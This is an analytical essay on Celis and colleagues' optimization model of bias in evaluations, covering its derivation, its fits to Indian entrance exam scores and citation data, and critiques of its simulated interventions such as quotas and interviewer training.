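# Bias in evaluation processes: the optimization-based model of Celis, Kumar, Mehrotra and Vishnoi

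## How the model is built: from true ability to biased scores

An evaluation process assigns a number to a person's worth for some task. Examples include entrance exams, job interviews, grant review panels and software that ranks applicants. Studies repeatedly find that some social groups receive lower or less reliable scores than others. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mathematical account of how this happens. Its starting points include findings that women receive lower competence scores than equally qualified men in hiring and peer review, and that widely used risk-assessment tools wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely violent reoffenders twice as often as white defendants.

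Celis and colleagues explain how scores can differ between groups even when the groups are equally able and nobody in the process means any harm. In their account, information about some people takes more resources to obtain, and overrating a person can have worse consequences than underrating them. If either the resources needed or the consequences vary by group, the scores can too.

### Earlier models of biased scores

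The simplest way to model a biased evaluator is to lower one group's scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, modeled a hiring committee this way as it picks a few finalists from a large pool. Every candidate has a hidden potential, such as the number of citations a researcher will collect over a career. All potentials come from the same power law, a distribution in which most values are small and a few are enormous. The committee sees the potential of majority candidates correctly and divides everyone else's by a fixed number β above 1. At β = 1.25, a researcher who will collect 1,000 citations looks like one who will collect 800. Kleinberg and Raghavan considered this a reasonable approximation to experiments on how people rate candidates, and left random noise in the estimates as a possible extension.

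*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) keeps the noise but not the shrinking. In its model, true quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, and the evaluator sees that quality plus a random error that averages zero. Only the typical size of the error depends on the group. It may be larger for one group because its members' test performance varies more, or because evaluators have less experience judging them. For example, France's 40 largest companies had only one woman chief executive among them between 2016 and 2020.

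Celis and colleagues describe this as a model in which the disadvantaged group has the noisier scores, but Emelianov and colleagues do not require the noisier group to be the minority. Their results show that when fewer than half of the candidates are selected, an evaluator who takes the highest estimates picks a larger share of the noisier group, because large errors give more of its members very high estimates. For example, if true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and errors have a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 15 in the other, about 1.3 percent of the first group appears to be above 75, against 8.3 percent of the second. Noise alone therefore does not keep a group out of a competitive selection and may let too many of its members in, so a model of disadvantage in that setting also needs some downward skew.

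Both models also assume the bias, as a factor or as a noise level, rather than deriving it. Celis and colleagues wanted a single framework that yields skew and noise together. Their framework recovers the score distributions of the noise model exactly. It can only imitate the shrinking model, because dividing by β pushes the lowest possible score below the lowest possible potential, while their framework keeps scores and true values in the same range. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025), by Kumar and Vishnoi, two of the 2023 paper's four authors, again describes a group's disadvantage with one parameter between 0 and 1, this time for candidates who apply to two institutions.

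*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) surveys older explanations from economics. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker proposed in 1957, employers dislike hiring members of a group and count that dislike as a cost, whereas nobody in the model of Celis and colleagues needs to have such a preference. In statistical discrimination, which goes back to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow in the early 1970s, employers care only about productivity and use group membership as a clue to it. Celis and colleagues instead try to explain why the evaluations that reach such an employer would be worse for one group. The closest work in Onuchic's survey is probably that on rational inattention, although there the employer really does choose how precisely to learn a worker's skill, and greater precision takes more effort.

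### Densities, losses and entropy

The model of Celis and colleagues uses two probability densities. A density describes how a continuous quantity is spread over its possible values, and the area under it between two points is the probability that the quantity falls between them. If exam scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the density is 0.01 everywhere in that range, and the probability of a score between 60 and 70 is 10 × 0.01, or 10 percent. The true density is the distribution of true utility, a person's actual value for the task, which the evaluator cannot see. The observed density is the distribution of scores that the evaluation process produces for a group.

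A loss function ℓ(x, v) measures how bad it is to give the estimate x to someone whose true utility is v. The usual choice is squared loss, (x − v)². For a candidate worth 60, estimates of 70 and 50 both have a squared loss of 100. For quantities such as citation counts, where a few people have enormous values, Celis and colleagues prefer the log-ratio loss ln(x/v), which depends on the ratio of the estimate to the true value. This loss is positive for overestimates but, unlike squared loss, negative for underestimates, and it keeps falling as the estimate gets lower. For the same candidate, an estimate of 70 has a log-ratio loss of about 0.15, and an estimate of 50 has a loss of about −0.18.

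Differential entropy measures how spread out a density is. For a density f it is −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, which equals the natural logarithm of the interval's width when f is uniform over an interval. Scores spread evenly over 100 points have an entropy of about 4.6, and over 10 points about 2.3. Entropy can also be negative, as it is for scores spread evenly over half a point, where it is about −0.7. It depends on the units, so regrading the same exam from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100 lowers every entropy by about 4.6, although nobody's result has changed. An entropy therefore means little by itself, but one can compare the entropies of two groups whose scores are on the same scale.

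### Four steps to the program

Celis and colleagues begin with one person whose true utility v is a fixed number. The evaluation is not perfectly accurate, but its expected loss is at most Δ. Many densities of scores meet this bound, so they choose one using the maximum-entropy principle. This standard rule in statistics is to take the most spread-out density that fits what is known, since any other would add an unfounded assumption. Suppose v is 60 and the expected squared loss may be at most 100. A uniform density about 35 points wide, centred on 60, just meets the bound and has an entropy of 3.54. A bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10 also just meets it and has an entropy of 3.72, the highest possible within the bound. With the log-ratio loss, the same method gives a Pareto density, the standard form of a power law.

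Celis and colleagues next fix a minimum entropy τ and minimise the loss, instead of fixing the loss and maximising the entropy. The two problems are mathematically equivalent. In the example, if the entropy must be at least 3.72, the smallest achievable loss is 100, from the same bell curve. Entropy, which reflected the modeller's caution about assuming too much in the first version, is now a property of the evaluation itself, with τ setting the minimum vagueness of the scores. Celis and colleagues call τ the resource-information parameter and tie it to the time, money and mental effort that both sides spend on conveying what the person is worth. A high τ means that the same information takes more resources to get.

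The paper's introduction describes τ as a lower bound on the amount of information that evaluator and candidate exchange. If this means information about the candidate, it is backwards, because raising the minimum entropy forces the scores to spread out, and they then reveal less. The direction is correct in the derivation. As τ rises without limit, the scores approach an even spread, which reveals nothing about v, and as τ falls without limit, they converge on v. The second limit holds for squared loss, but under the log-ratio loss, which rewards underestimates, the scores converge on the lowest score the scale allows, regardless of v.

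The third step makes the loss lopsided. Celis and colleagues multiply it by a factor α, the risk-averseness parameter, whenever the estimate is at or above the truth:

L(x, v) = α · ℓ(x, v) if x ≥ v

L(x, v) = ℓ(x, v) if x < v

With squared loss and α = 2, rating a candidate 10 points too high gives a loss of 200, and rating them 10 points too low gives a loss of 100. At α = 1 the two losses are equal. The main theory assumes α is at least 1, but values between 0 and 1 also make sense. They describe what Celis and colleagues call a risk-eager process, in which underestimates give a larger loss than overestimates of the same size. A constant multiplier is one way to express risk aversion, and they say that others would fit into the same framework.

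So far v has been one known number. In the last step it varies according to the true density, written p(v) here, and the loss is averaged over all its values. For a single estimate x, this average is the expected loss, I(x). Suppose half the people in a group are worth 50 and half are worth 70, and the loss is squared with α = 2. Giving everyone 60, the true average, has an expected loss of 150. Giving everyone 57 has an expected loss of 133.5, and the minimum is at about 56.7. This lower score comes entirely from the extra weight on overestimates, since the calculation uses no information about which group this is or whether its members deserve less.

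The full program is then:

Choose the density f that minimises ∫ [ ∫ L(x, v) f(x) dx ] p(v) dv

subject to −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx ≥ τ

Here x is a score and v is a true utility, and both range over the same set of values, such as all real numbers or all numbers from 1 upward. The unknown is f, the density of the scores. The inner integral averages the lopsided loss L over the scores that f produces, and the outer integral averages the result over the true density p. The second line sets a minimum for the entropy of f. Under fairly mild conditions the program has exactly one solution, in which the density of a score x falls exponentially as its expected loss I(x) grows.

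The same f appears inside the bracket for every value of v, so weak and strong candidates face the same distribution of scores. The program determines how a group's scores are distributed, but not which member gets which score. It therefore contains the noise model of Emelianov and colleagues only in the sense that it reproduces the overall distribution of scores. In their model, better candidates tend to receive better estimates, and the program does not capture that link between a person and their score. To describe one individual, one can let p shrink to a single point, so that f is the distribution of scores that person might get.

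The program describes the evaluation process as a whole, including the social setting around it. Celis and colleagues point out that "neither the evaluator nor the individual is solving" this problem. The evaluator may be a committee, an exam or an algorithm with no attitude to risk, which makes the model widely applicable. It also means that one could not find α and τ by questioning an interviewer.

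### What the two parameters stand for

Most of the examples for τ involve unfamiliarity. An interviewer who does not share a candidate's first language has to work harder to understand the same answer. An admissions reader knows what a given grade average means at a well-known university but not at an obscure one. Finding out takes time, and if the reader doesn't make the effort, graduates of well-known universities keep their advantage. Candidates may also have to work harder. In a timed exam, someone less used to the language of the test or its style of question may not grasp a problem as well as someone who could afford a training course.

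In these examples, τ reflects both how hard information is to get and how much effort people put into getting it. If the admissions office gives its readers twice as long for files from unknown schools, the files are no easier to understand, but τ falls because the scores are less vague. Celis and colleagues use τ in both ways, and their optimization program has no separate term for effort. One therefore cannot tell from an estimate of τ whether a group is intrinsically harder to assess or the institution has put less work into assessing it.

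The main explanation for α is accountability. When there are plenty of applicants, an evaluator who overrates someone may have to answer for a bad hire, while rejecting a good candidate usually goes unnoticed. Candidates can be cautious too. Someone who fears rejection may ask for less than the expected salary, and Celis and colleagues cite research which found that negotiating harms women more than men. In their grading example, an answer deserves 0.6 of a point, but the examiner can only award 0 or 1. A fair examiner would give the point 60 percent of the time. An examiner who is wary of being generous to a particular group gives it less often, and α measures how much less.

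That examiner treats groups differently without necessarily intending to, which is about as close as the model comes to ordinary prejudice. Celis and colleagues suggest that α can also represent how family income, through test preparation, skews scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. That skew doesn't depend on an evaluator's fear of overrating anyone, so it seems fairer to treat α as a general measure of downward skew, with risk aversion as one of several possible causes.

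### The premise of equal ability

Everything above assumes that all groups share one true density, p. The parameters α and τ and the loss function may differ between groups, but p may not. Celis and colleagues adopt this premise from earlier work, including the two models they build on. Kleinberg and Raghavan gave two reasons for it. In many settings the underlying differences between groups appear small next to the effects of bias, and in any formal analysis the case of identical groups is the first one to understand. The first is an empirical claim that would need checking for each exam or job. The second is a reason to study identical groups first, but it gives no evidence that the premise is true in any particular setting.

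Whether it is plausible that the two groups share a true density depends on what true utility means. Celis and colleagues cite evidence that family money affects SAT scores. If a student's true utility is what they could achieve given the same schooling as everyone else, the effect of private tutoring is bias and the premise is plausible. If it is how well the student will cope with next autumn's calculus course, some of the gap that unequal schooling produces may be a real difference in utility by the time of the exam, and then the premise is false. The optimization program cannot determine which definition is right. Because it assumes a shared density, anyone who fits it to two groups with different scores has to attribute the whole gap to α and τ. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that if the premise is false, a policymaker who relies on the model may overestimate or underestimate what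 a remedy would achieve, and so choose the wrong one.

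## How well the model fits exam scores and citation counts

Celis and colleagues tested whether the model can turn one group's scores into another's. They took the advantaged group's scores as the true density, assuming that nothing distorts them, and searched for the parameter values that bring the model's output closest to the disadvantaged group's scores. They did this for an Indian entrance exam, citation counts and an artificial network.

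### The fitting procedure

The main text describes the fit as a search over α and τ. The appendix adds a third parameter, the shift v0, which moves the point at which the penalty changes. If v0 is −10, the model treats a person worth 60 as if they were worth 50, and the weight α applies to every estimate above 50. The shift can therefore move a whole distribution up or down without changing its shape much.

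Celis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0001 to 100, τ from 0.1 to 10, and v0 across the range of possible scores. For each combination, a program computed the expected loss of every possible score. It then built the density that falls exponentially with that loss, adjusting the steepness until the entropy equaled τ. They kept the combination whose density had the smallest total variation distance from the real scores.

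Total variation distance is half the total absolute difference between two densities. Suppose 20 percent of one group get a low grade, 50 percent a middle grade and 30 percent a high grade, while in another group the shares are 30, 50 and 20 percent. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the distance is half of 20 points, or 0.10. Making the second group's shares match the first's would require changing the grades of 10 percent of its members. The distance ranges from 0 for identical densities to 1 for densities that do not overlap.

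This measure is not very sensitive to errors among the highest scores. About 2 percent of the exam's candidates won a place in 2009, so a model that predicted no scores in that range would add at most 0.02 to the distance. Celis and colleagues therefore refitted the model for their simulation of admissions, using only candidates with at least 80 marks.

Celis, Kumar, Mehrotra and Vishnoi fit the model on 80% of the data and test it on the remaining 20%. This guards against overfitting, although a model with three parameters could hardly overfit samples this large. The test data come from the same exam and year as the data used for fitting, so this test cannot show whether the fitted values would hold for another year or exam.

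### Exam scores, citations and an artificial network

The exam scores come from the 2009 Joint Entrance Exam, which decided admission to the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of highly selective engineering schools. The data cover 384,977 candidates and became public through a Right to Information request. Celis and colleagues compared the candidates by gender and by birth category, an official label of social background in which the general category is the most privileged. The 232,334 candidates in the general category scored 35.1 on average, and the other 152,643 averaged 18.2.

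*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020), by Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, gives more detail on the same data. Scores ranged from −86 to 424, with negative scores possible because wrong answers can lose marks. The 286,942 men averaged 30.79 with a standard deviation of 51.80, and the 98,028 women averaged 21.24 with a standard deviation of 39.27. Even so, the total variation distance between smooth curves fitted to the two groups' scores was only 0.074.

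The citation data come from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, which lists about 47 million papers. Here a person's utility is the total number of citations to their first-author papers. Celis and colleagues guessed gender from first names, using US Social Security records, and kept a name only if more than 90 percent of Americans with that name are of one gender. They also dropped very short first names, which are often abbreviations. These filters removed about half of the authors, probably including many whose names are rare in the United States, and left 3.9 million women and 5.1 million men.

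The network is simulated and grows from 50 nodes to 10,000. Each new node is randomly assigned to one of two groups and links to one existing node. It is more likely to link to a node that already has many links, but half as likely to link to a node in the disadvantaged group as to an equally connected node in the other group. A node's utility is its number of links. This is the only dataset in which the groups are known to be equal apart from the bias, because the simulation makes them equal.

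### The distances

The table gives the distance between each model's best fit and the disadvantaged group's scores. Celis and colleagues also fitted two restricted versions of their own model, one with a symmetric loss (α = 1) and one with τ fixed at the entropy of the advantaged group's scores. The other models in the comparison are Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, which shrinks scores by a constant factor, and Emelianov and colleagues' model, which adds noise.

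| Data | Full model | α fixed at 1 | τ fixed | Shrinking model | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, by birth category | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Exam, by gender | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Citations, by gender | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Artificial network | 0.03 | 0.05 | 10.0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The 10.0 must be a misprint, since the distance cannot exceed 1. The conference version has the same figure, so comparing the two versions does not reveal the intended number.

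The full model's advantage is clearest for citations, where its distance is 0.03, compared with 0.08 and 0.13 for the other two models. For exam scores by birth category, its distance is only 0.01 lower than the noise model's, and the table has no margins of error to show whether that difference is meaningful. For exam scores by gender, it ties with the shrinking model. The raw distance between men's and women's scores was already about 0.07, so on this measure none of the three models does noticeably better than leaving the men's scores unchanged.

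The noise model adds noise to scores, which can only widen their distribution. The women's scores are less spread out than the men's, so the model can only usefully shift the men's scores up or down.

The full model is also more flexible, with three adjustable parameters, α, τ and v0. Each competing model has two, a shift and either a shrinking factor or a noise level. Celis and colleagues also chose the loss function after looking at the shape of the data, using squared loss for the exam and log-ratio loss for citations and the network. The improvement on citations seems to justify an extra parameter, but the parameter is harder to justify where the fit improves by 0.01 or not at all.

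### What the fitted parameters mean

According to the captions in the appendix of Celis and colleagues, the best fits have these values:

| Data | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Exam, by birth category | 0.0003 | 1.51 |
| Exam, by gender | 0.0003 | 1.51 |
| Citations, by gender | 22.78 | 2.09 |
| Artificial network | 1.92 | 3.19 |

In the paper's explanation of bias, disadvantaged groups face a higher α. For the exam, however, α is far below 1, in the range the paper calls risk-eager. With α at 0.0003, rating a candidate 10 marks too high gives a squared loss of 0.03, while rating them 10 marks too low gives 100. An evaluation process like that would push scores up. The lower average of the disadvantaged groups must therefore come from the shift v0, which amounts to a deduction for everybody in the group. The captions do not give the value of v0, and neither risk aversion nor the resources needed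 to acquire information explain the shift.

The search probably settled on such a tiny α because of the general shape of exam scores. With squared loss and α = 1, the expected loss of a score is its squared distance from the true average plus a constant. The model then always produces a bell curve, whatever the true density, but exam scores do not follow one. In a bell curve with the same average and spread as the real scores, the top 7,400 candidates would start at about 130 marks, but the actual threshold was 167. To produce such a long upper tail with squared loss, the model has to assign little loss to high scores, which a very small α does.

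Men's scores have a long upper tail too. In the table, the best bell curve is 0.15 away from the women's scores, and the men's scores are only about 0.07 away from the women's, so every bell curve must be at least about 0.07 away from the men's scores. The model with α = 1 therefore could not reproduce even the scores that Celis and colleagues treat as unbiased, and α would have to differ from 1 even if there were no gap. Fitting the model to the advantaged group's own scores would be a useful check. If α again came out far below 1, it would reflect the exam rather than the treatment of women or of less privileged candidates.

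The value of τ is also a problem, because an entropy of 1.51 corresponds to an even spread over four or five marks, which cannot be right for scores with a standard deviation of 39. Celis and colleagues probably grouped or rescaled the scores before fitting, so the value means little on the original scale. They also associate disadvantage with a higher τ, and so with more spread, but the women's scores are less spread out than the men's, and a change of scale would not explain that. Taken at face value, this would suggest that information about women took fewer resources to obtain.

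The result also depends on which part of the data one fits. For candidates with at least 80 marks, Celis and colleagues switched to the log-ratio loss. The plots in the conference version show the values 2.667 and 0.867, apparently α and τ. If so, the same exam looks strongly risk-eager across all candidates and moderately risk-averse among the best ones. The change of loss function is a simpler explanation for this difference than an evaluation process that behaves this way, though such a process is conceivable.

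For citations, an α of 22.78 is at least in the direction the theory predicts. The warning about shape still applies, because with the log-ratio loss and α = 1 the model can produce only power laws. If men's citation counts do not follow a pure power law, α would differ from 1 for them as well. It is unclear whose caution α would measure, since a citation total is the sum of choices by many other researchers. The total also depends on how many papers a person has written and how long ago. Celis and colleagues removed authors who began publishing before 1980 but did not otherwise adjust for career length.

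The network is a more favourable case for the model because the simulation builds in a known bias. The full model comes within 0.03 of the disadvantaged group's link counts, with an α of 1.92. This is close to the simulation's twofold preference for the other group, but the theory does not connect the two numbers. The simulation also has no evaluator who fears overrating anyone, so a good fit does not show that the bias arose in the way the model describes.

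### Biased marking or unequal schooling

A gap between two score distributions can arise before an exam, during it or in the marking. The fitting procedure uses only the final scores, so biased marking and poor schooling would give the same fitted values if they produced the same scores.

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* makes conflicting assumptions about the 2009 scores in two simulations. The first treats them as the true utilities of both men and women, then adds an imaginary biased employer. The second treats them as biased against women, on the grounds that fewer Indian girls than boys attend primary school and many girls have to leave early to work at home or marry. The paper therefore expects a woman to do better at an institute than a man with the same score. Testing this prediction requires data on how students did after admission.

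Using the same exam data, *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (2024) puts the factor by which bias shrinks scores at 0.69 for gender and 0.52 for birth category. These are the ratios of the group averages, 21.24 to 30.79 and 18.2 to 35.1. Calling such a ratio a bias parameter assumes that bias caused the entire gap.

For this exam, at least, one can rule out graders who were reluctant to give marks to women or lower-caste candidates, because no examiner decided the marks. eVidyarthi's *IIT JEE Paper 1 2009* (2015), a copy of the question paper, includes instructions to darken bubbles and fixed marks for each kind of answer. Time4Education's *IIT-JEE 2009 Paper 2* describes a similar scheme for the other paper. Addmen, a company that sells software for reading such forms, says in its *sample IIT JEE 2009 OMR SHEET* that the exam used machine-readable answer sheets.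 The following year, the physics and mathematics headings on the sheets were swapped. According to a reply in the Parliament of India, every sheet was therefore scored under both possible readings, and the higher result was kept.

Candidates' own caution could still have affected their scores. Time4Education lists questions that gave 3 marks for a right answer and took away 1 for a wrong one. With four options, a blind guess gains nothing on average, but a candidate who can exclude one option gains an average of a third of a mark by guessing, and loses that gain by being too cautious to guess. If one group was more cautious than another, its scores would have suffered without any biased marking. That would be risk aversion, though, and the fitted α suggests the opposite.

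Other factors could lower scores even if the exam were marked perfectly. Celis and colleagues note that children outside the general category are less likely to attend primary school and that less money is spent on their education. They also count expensive private coaching as a source of skew, and an exam offered only in English and Hindi as a barrier to information.

### An experiment that isolates the grader

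Measuring bias in marking requires identical answers with different names on them. Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, did this in India. They invited children aged 7 to 14 to sit an exam in mathematics, Hindi and art for a prize of 2,500 rupees, more than half their parents' monthly earnings. Sixty-nine took part. The researchers removed the names, copied the papers and gave each copy a cover sheet with a randomly chosen name, gender, age and caste. They paid 120 teachers to grade 25 papers each, which produced 3,000 grades. Because the caste labels were random, any consistent difference in grades between them had to come from the label.

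Exam papers with a lower-caste label received grades 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, or at most 1.5 percentage points. Gender and age labels made no detectable difference on average. The gap between children who actually belonged to high and lower castes was much larger, at 0.41 standard deviations. The labels were random, and a member of the research team who graded the papers without labels found almost the same difference, so that gap was in the answers themselves. In this experiment, biased grading would have added about a fifth to the existing gap. A model fitted only to the grades could not have separated the grading bias from that gap.

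The size of the effect is not settled. Ramachandran, Rustagi and Soldani, in *Discrimination by Teachers*, found that Indian teachers graded an equally good exam 0.29 standard deviations lower when it carried a lower-caste surname. That is several times the gap Hanna and Linden found, and large enough to matter to a student near a cutoff.

Some details of Hanna and Linden's experiment support the idea that poor information makes grading less fair. Teachers marked lower-caste papers down more at the start of their pile, when they were still unsure how to award partial credit. J-PAL's summary of the study, *Discrimination in Grading in India*, also reports some evidence that teachers spread out the grades of lower-caste papers, giving weak ones less and strong ones more. A higher τ would produce greater spread. Because the caste labels were assigned at random, any difference in spread between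 castes would come from the graders rather than the papers.

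## What the model implies for quotas, training and other interventions

A quota changes who gets chosen but not how they are evaluated, whereas training interviewers or translating an exam changes the evaluation itself. Celis and colleagues wanted to compare the two kinds of remedy, partly because institutions cannot always use quotas. In 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court effectively prohibited race-based affirmative action in college admissions.

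In their test, an institution has to pick k people from a pool. It sees only their observed scores and takes the k highest, but the selection is judged by the total true utility of the people chosen. If biased scores lead it to pick someone with a true utility of 60 over someone with 80, the total is 20 lower.

### How noise changes who gets in

If true utility follows a bell curve, the loss is squared and α is 1, then a higher τ only widens the bell curve of scores, as noise does in Emelianov and colleagues' model. If τ is about 0.35 higher for the disadvantaged group, the variance of its scores is twice that of the advantaged group. If the cutoff is one standard deviation of the advantaged group's scores above the average, 15.9 percent of the advantaged group and 24.0 percent of the disadvantaged group get in. If it is the same distance below the average, the figures are 84.1 and 76.0 percent.

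Lowering τ can therefore reduce the number of places the disadvantaged group gets. Celis and colleagues write that if all the interventions being considered reduce risk aversion or resource constraints, any that a policymaker picks should still benefit that group. But in the example with the high cutoff, better interviewer training would lower the group's success rate from 24.0 to 15.9 percent. The selection might become more accurate, but most people would expect a different benefit from training.

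### The simulated selection

The main simulation uses the 2009 entrance exam scores. The advantaged group has 1,000 people, whose observed scores equal their true utilities. The disadvantaged group has 500, 1,000 or 1,500 people according to the text, though the figure shows 2,000 instead of 1,500. Both groups' true utilities come from the same density, but the disadvantaged group's observed scores come from the fitted model. Celis and colleagues varied k from 50 to 1,000 and averaged the results over 100 runs.

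Celis, Kumar, Mehrotra and Vishnoi compared four interventions. Equal representation selects the same number of people from each group, and proportional representation selects the same fraction. With groups of 1,000 and 500 and 300 places, equal representation selects 150 from each group, while proportional representation selects 200 and 100. The other two change the disadvantaged group's α or τ by 50 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. The change in α represents a measure such as structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same kind of questions. The change in τ represents training that helps interviewers learn more in the same time.

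For each intervention, Celis and colleagues calculated the ratio of the total true utility of the people selected with it to the total without any intervention. They report that each intervention had the highest ratio for some combination of k and group sizes. They argue that a policymaker could therefore use the model to find the best intervention for a particular case.

### Why proportional representation is hard to beat

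Much of this result follows from the assumption that everyone in the disadvantaged group keeps their rank within the group. A person whose true utility is higher than that of 90 percent of the group also scores higher than 90 percent of it. Scores for the group as a whole can still be wrong, but the only selection mistake this can cause is taking too many or too few people from each group.

The best selection takes everyone above a single cutoff in true utility. Both groups have the same true density, so about the same fraction of each is above that cutoff, and proportional representation takes the same fraction of each. It falls short of the best selection only when chance makes the fractions above the cutoff differ. For instance, among 2,000 people in two equal groups, the best 200 might include 107 from one group and 93 from the other. If true utility followed a bell curve with the average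 and spread of the men's exam scores, proportional representation would lose about 13 marks on average out of a total of about 24,300, or 0.05 percent. No other intervention could beat it by more than that on average in this case.

Equal representation is identical to proportional representation when the groups are the same size, but performs worse when their sizes differ. With groups of 1,000 and 500 and 1,000 places, it gives each group 500 places and so admits everyone in the smaller group. On the same bell curve, its total would be about 13 percent below that of proportional representation. Changing α or τ can match proportional representation at values of k where the scores happen to produce the right split between the groups. If the simulation followed its stated settings, the claim that every intervention performs best in some cases must rest on ties or on leads too small to see in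 a plot whose axis runs from 1.0 to 1.4.

Keeping the ranks fixed also removes the main benefit of better information, which is telling stronger candidates from weaker ones within a group. Suppose two groups of equal size each have an average true quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and an institution selects a tenth of the combined pool. It measures one group exactly, but the other group's scores have twice the variance of its true quality. The table shows the average true quality of the people selected. In the first column, the noisy group's ranks are correct, as in the simulation. In the second, the extra variance is random error, as in the noise model of Emelianov and colleagues.

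| Selection | Ranks correct | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 67.1 | 63.9 |
| Proportional representation | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Highest scores, noise removed | 67.5 | 67.5 |

A quota achieves as much as perfect measurement if evaluations rank candidates correctly within each group. When random error is added, the quota gains 1.1 points, compared with 3.6 for perfect measurement. Real interviews and exams surely have some random error, so the simulation probably understates how much training can help.

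### Which way the parameters moved

The text describes structured interviews as moving α closer to 1 and training as lowering τ, and the figure's legend matches. But the formulas in the same section halve α, and they raise τ by 50% instead of lowering it.

Neither way of changing α makes much sense when its fitted value is 0.0003. Halving α moves it further from 1. Moving it halfway to 1 would give about 0.5, but a higher α lowers scores, so this would hurt the group it was meant to help. A structured interview also can't reduce evaluators' fear of overrating people, because an α of 0.0003 means they have no such fear.

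The figure labels in the conference version of the paper include 1.444 and 0.361. These may be the values of τ before and after a cut, although the cut would be 75 percent rather than 50. The direction of both changes is unclear from the paper, but could be checked in the public code repository it lists.

### Quotas, coaching and languages in Indian admissions

A second simulation uses a real quota. In 2009 the Indian Institutes of Technology had 7,440 seats and reserved 3,688 of them for candidates outside the general category, who could also win more than that number. Celis and colleagues compared this reservation with changes of 0 to 100 percent in α and τ.

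Celis, Kumar, Mehrotra and Vishnoi connect α to the cost of private coaching. In 2022 the Delhi government set up free coaching for students at government-funded schools, and other states have similar programmes. But free coaching may also teach students things they will need in their degree. It would then raise their true utility as well as remove a bias, and the model cannot represent that.

"Bias in Evaluation Processes" connects τ to the languages of the exam, which in 2023 was still offered only in English and Hindi. Only 44 percent of Indians report one of these as their first language, and fewer than 68 percent list either among the three languages they are most comfortable with. Candidates who are not comfortable in either also have to spend time learning one before the exam. The screening test that precedes the exam added 11 regional languages in 2021.

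The simulation uses a density fitted only to candidates with at least 80 marks, but its group sizes include all 384,977 applicants. As described, it therefore draws the entire applicant pool from a density that fits only the highest scorers.

The result resembles the earlier one. The reservation, the change in α and the change in τ each outperform the other two at some strength, and larger changes in α and τ bring larger gains. A policymaker who knew how much free coaching would change α could compare coaching with the reservation. Celis and colleagues do not estimate how much a coaching programme or an additional language would change either parameter, so policymakers cannot yet use the simulation to rank actual policies.

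Other interventions also have less room to improve on the reservation than this suggests. Candidates outside the general category made up 39.6 percent of applicants, so proportional representation would give them about 2,950 seats, while the reservation gives them 3,688. If ranks are correct and high scores roughly follow a power law, the additional seats reduce total true utility by at most about half a percent, so no other intervention could beat the reservation by more than that. Yet the axis runs to 1.2 in the plot for τ and only to about 1.08 in the plot for α, which also includes the reservation. Unless the τ axis is longer than it needs to be, changing τ beat the reservation by far more than the stated assumptions allow.

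The reported gains from changing τ are also puzzling because, with the log-ratio loss used here, lowering τ crowds the scores toward the bottom of the scale. Fewer disadvantaged candidates would then reach the cutoff, and if they were already underrepresented, they would become even more so. The gains would fit an increase in τ better, as in the formulas. But by the paper's reasoning, offering the exam in more languages lowers τ, so the model would predict that it does harm.

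### Limits that the paper acknowledges

Celis and colleagues say that their model covers evaluation along one dimension or several independent ones. A panel that scores applicants on both grades and research potential would usually violate this condition, because the two are correlated. The model also cannot predict long-term effects. Better schooling, for example, may help people in other exams and later job applications, so its benefits could be larger than those in the simulation.

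The model also leaves out how candidates respond to interventions. A quota or a coaching programme may change how much effort people think is worthwhile. Since the predictions may be wrong, Celis and colleagues recommend checking an intervention's effects after introducing it. Two papers from 2025, each by some of the same researchers, address some of the model's omissions. Both describe disadvantage with a single multiplying factor rather than with α and τ.

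### Two institutions with overlapping criteria

Kumar and Vishnoi study what happens when candidates apply to two institutions. Each candidate has two independent attributes, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first institution scores candidates only on the first attribute. The second uses a weighted average of the two attributes, with weight γ on the first, so γ = 1 means the institutions judge candidates identically and γ = 0 means their judgments are unrelated. Both institutions multiply the scores of the disadvantaged group by β, which is at most 1. In the main version, every candidate prefers the first institution.

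With very many candidates, each institution has a fixed cutoff. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and each institution has enough places for a fraction c of one group. The first institution's cutoff s must satisfy (1 − s) + (1 − s/β) = c, where the first bracket is the share of the advantaged group it admits and the second is the share of the disadvantaged group. This gives s = (2 − c)/(1 + 1/β). With β = 0.8 and c = 0.4, enough places for a fifth of all candidates, the cutoff is 0.711. The first institution then admits 28.9 percent of the advantaged group and 11.1 percent of the disadvantaged group.

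The outcome at the second institution depends on γ. If γ is 1, the second institution continues down the same ranking. The first has already taken many of the strongest advantaged candidates, and the second admits 17.8 percent of the advantaged group and 22.2 percent of the disadvantaged group. If γ is 0, the advantaged candidates whom the first institution rejected are considered again on a new attribute, to which the bias also applies. The second institution then admits 24.3 percent of the advantaged group and 15.7 percent of the disadvantaged group.

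Kumar and Vishnoi measure the overall result by the representation ratio, the share of the disadvantaged group admitted anywhere divided by the same share for the advantaged group. In this example it is 0.71 when γ is 1 and 0.50 when γ is 0, although the bias in each evaluation is the same in both cases. They prove that the ratio rises with γ, and find that even a modest loss of correlation can make it drop sharply. They also identify critical values of γ at which the second institution's pattern of selection changes.

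This suggests that institutions could raise representation by making their criteria more alike, even if they cannot reduce the bias. A model with one institution cannot include this intervention. Kumar and Vishnoi map the combinations of β and γ that reach a given target, so that a designer can look for the least demanding one. However, the representation ratio does not measure what the second institution gives up. In their model, γ also determines what that institution values, so raising γ means that it gives less weight to the second attribute.

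### Candidates who expect a smaller reward

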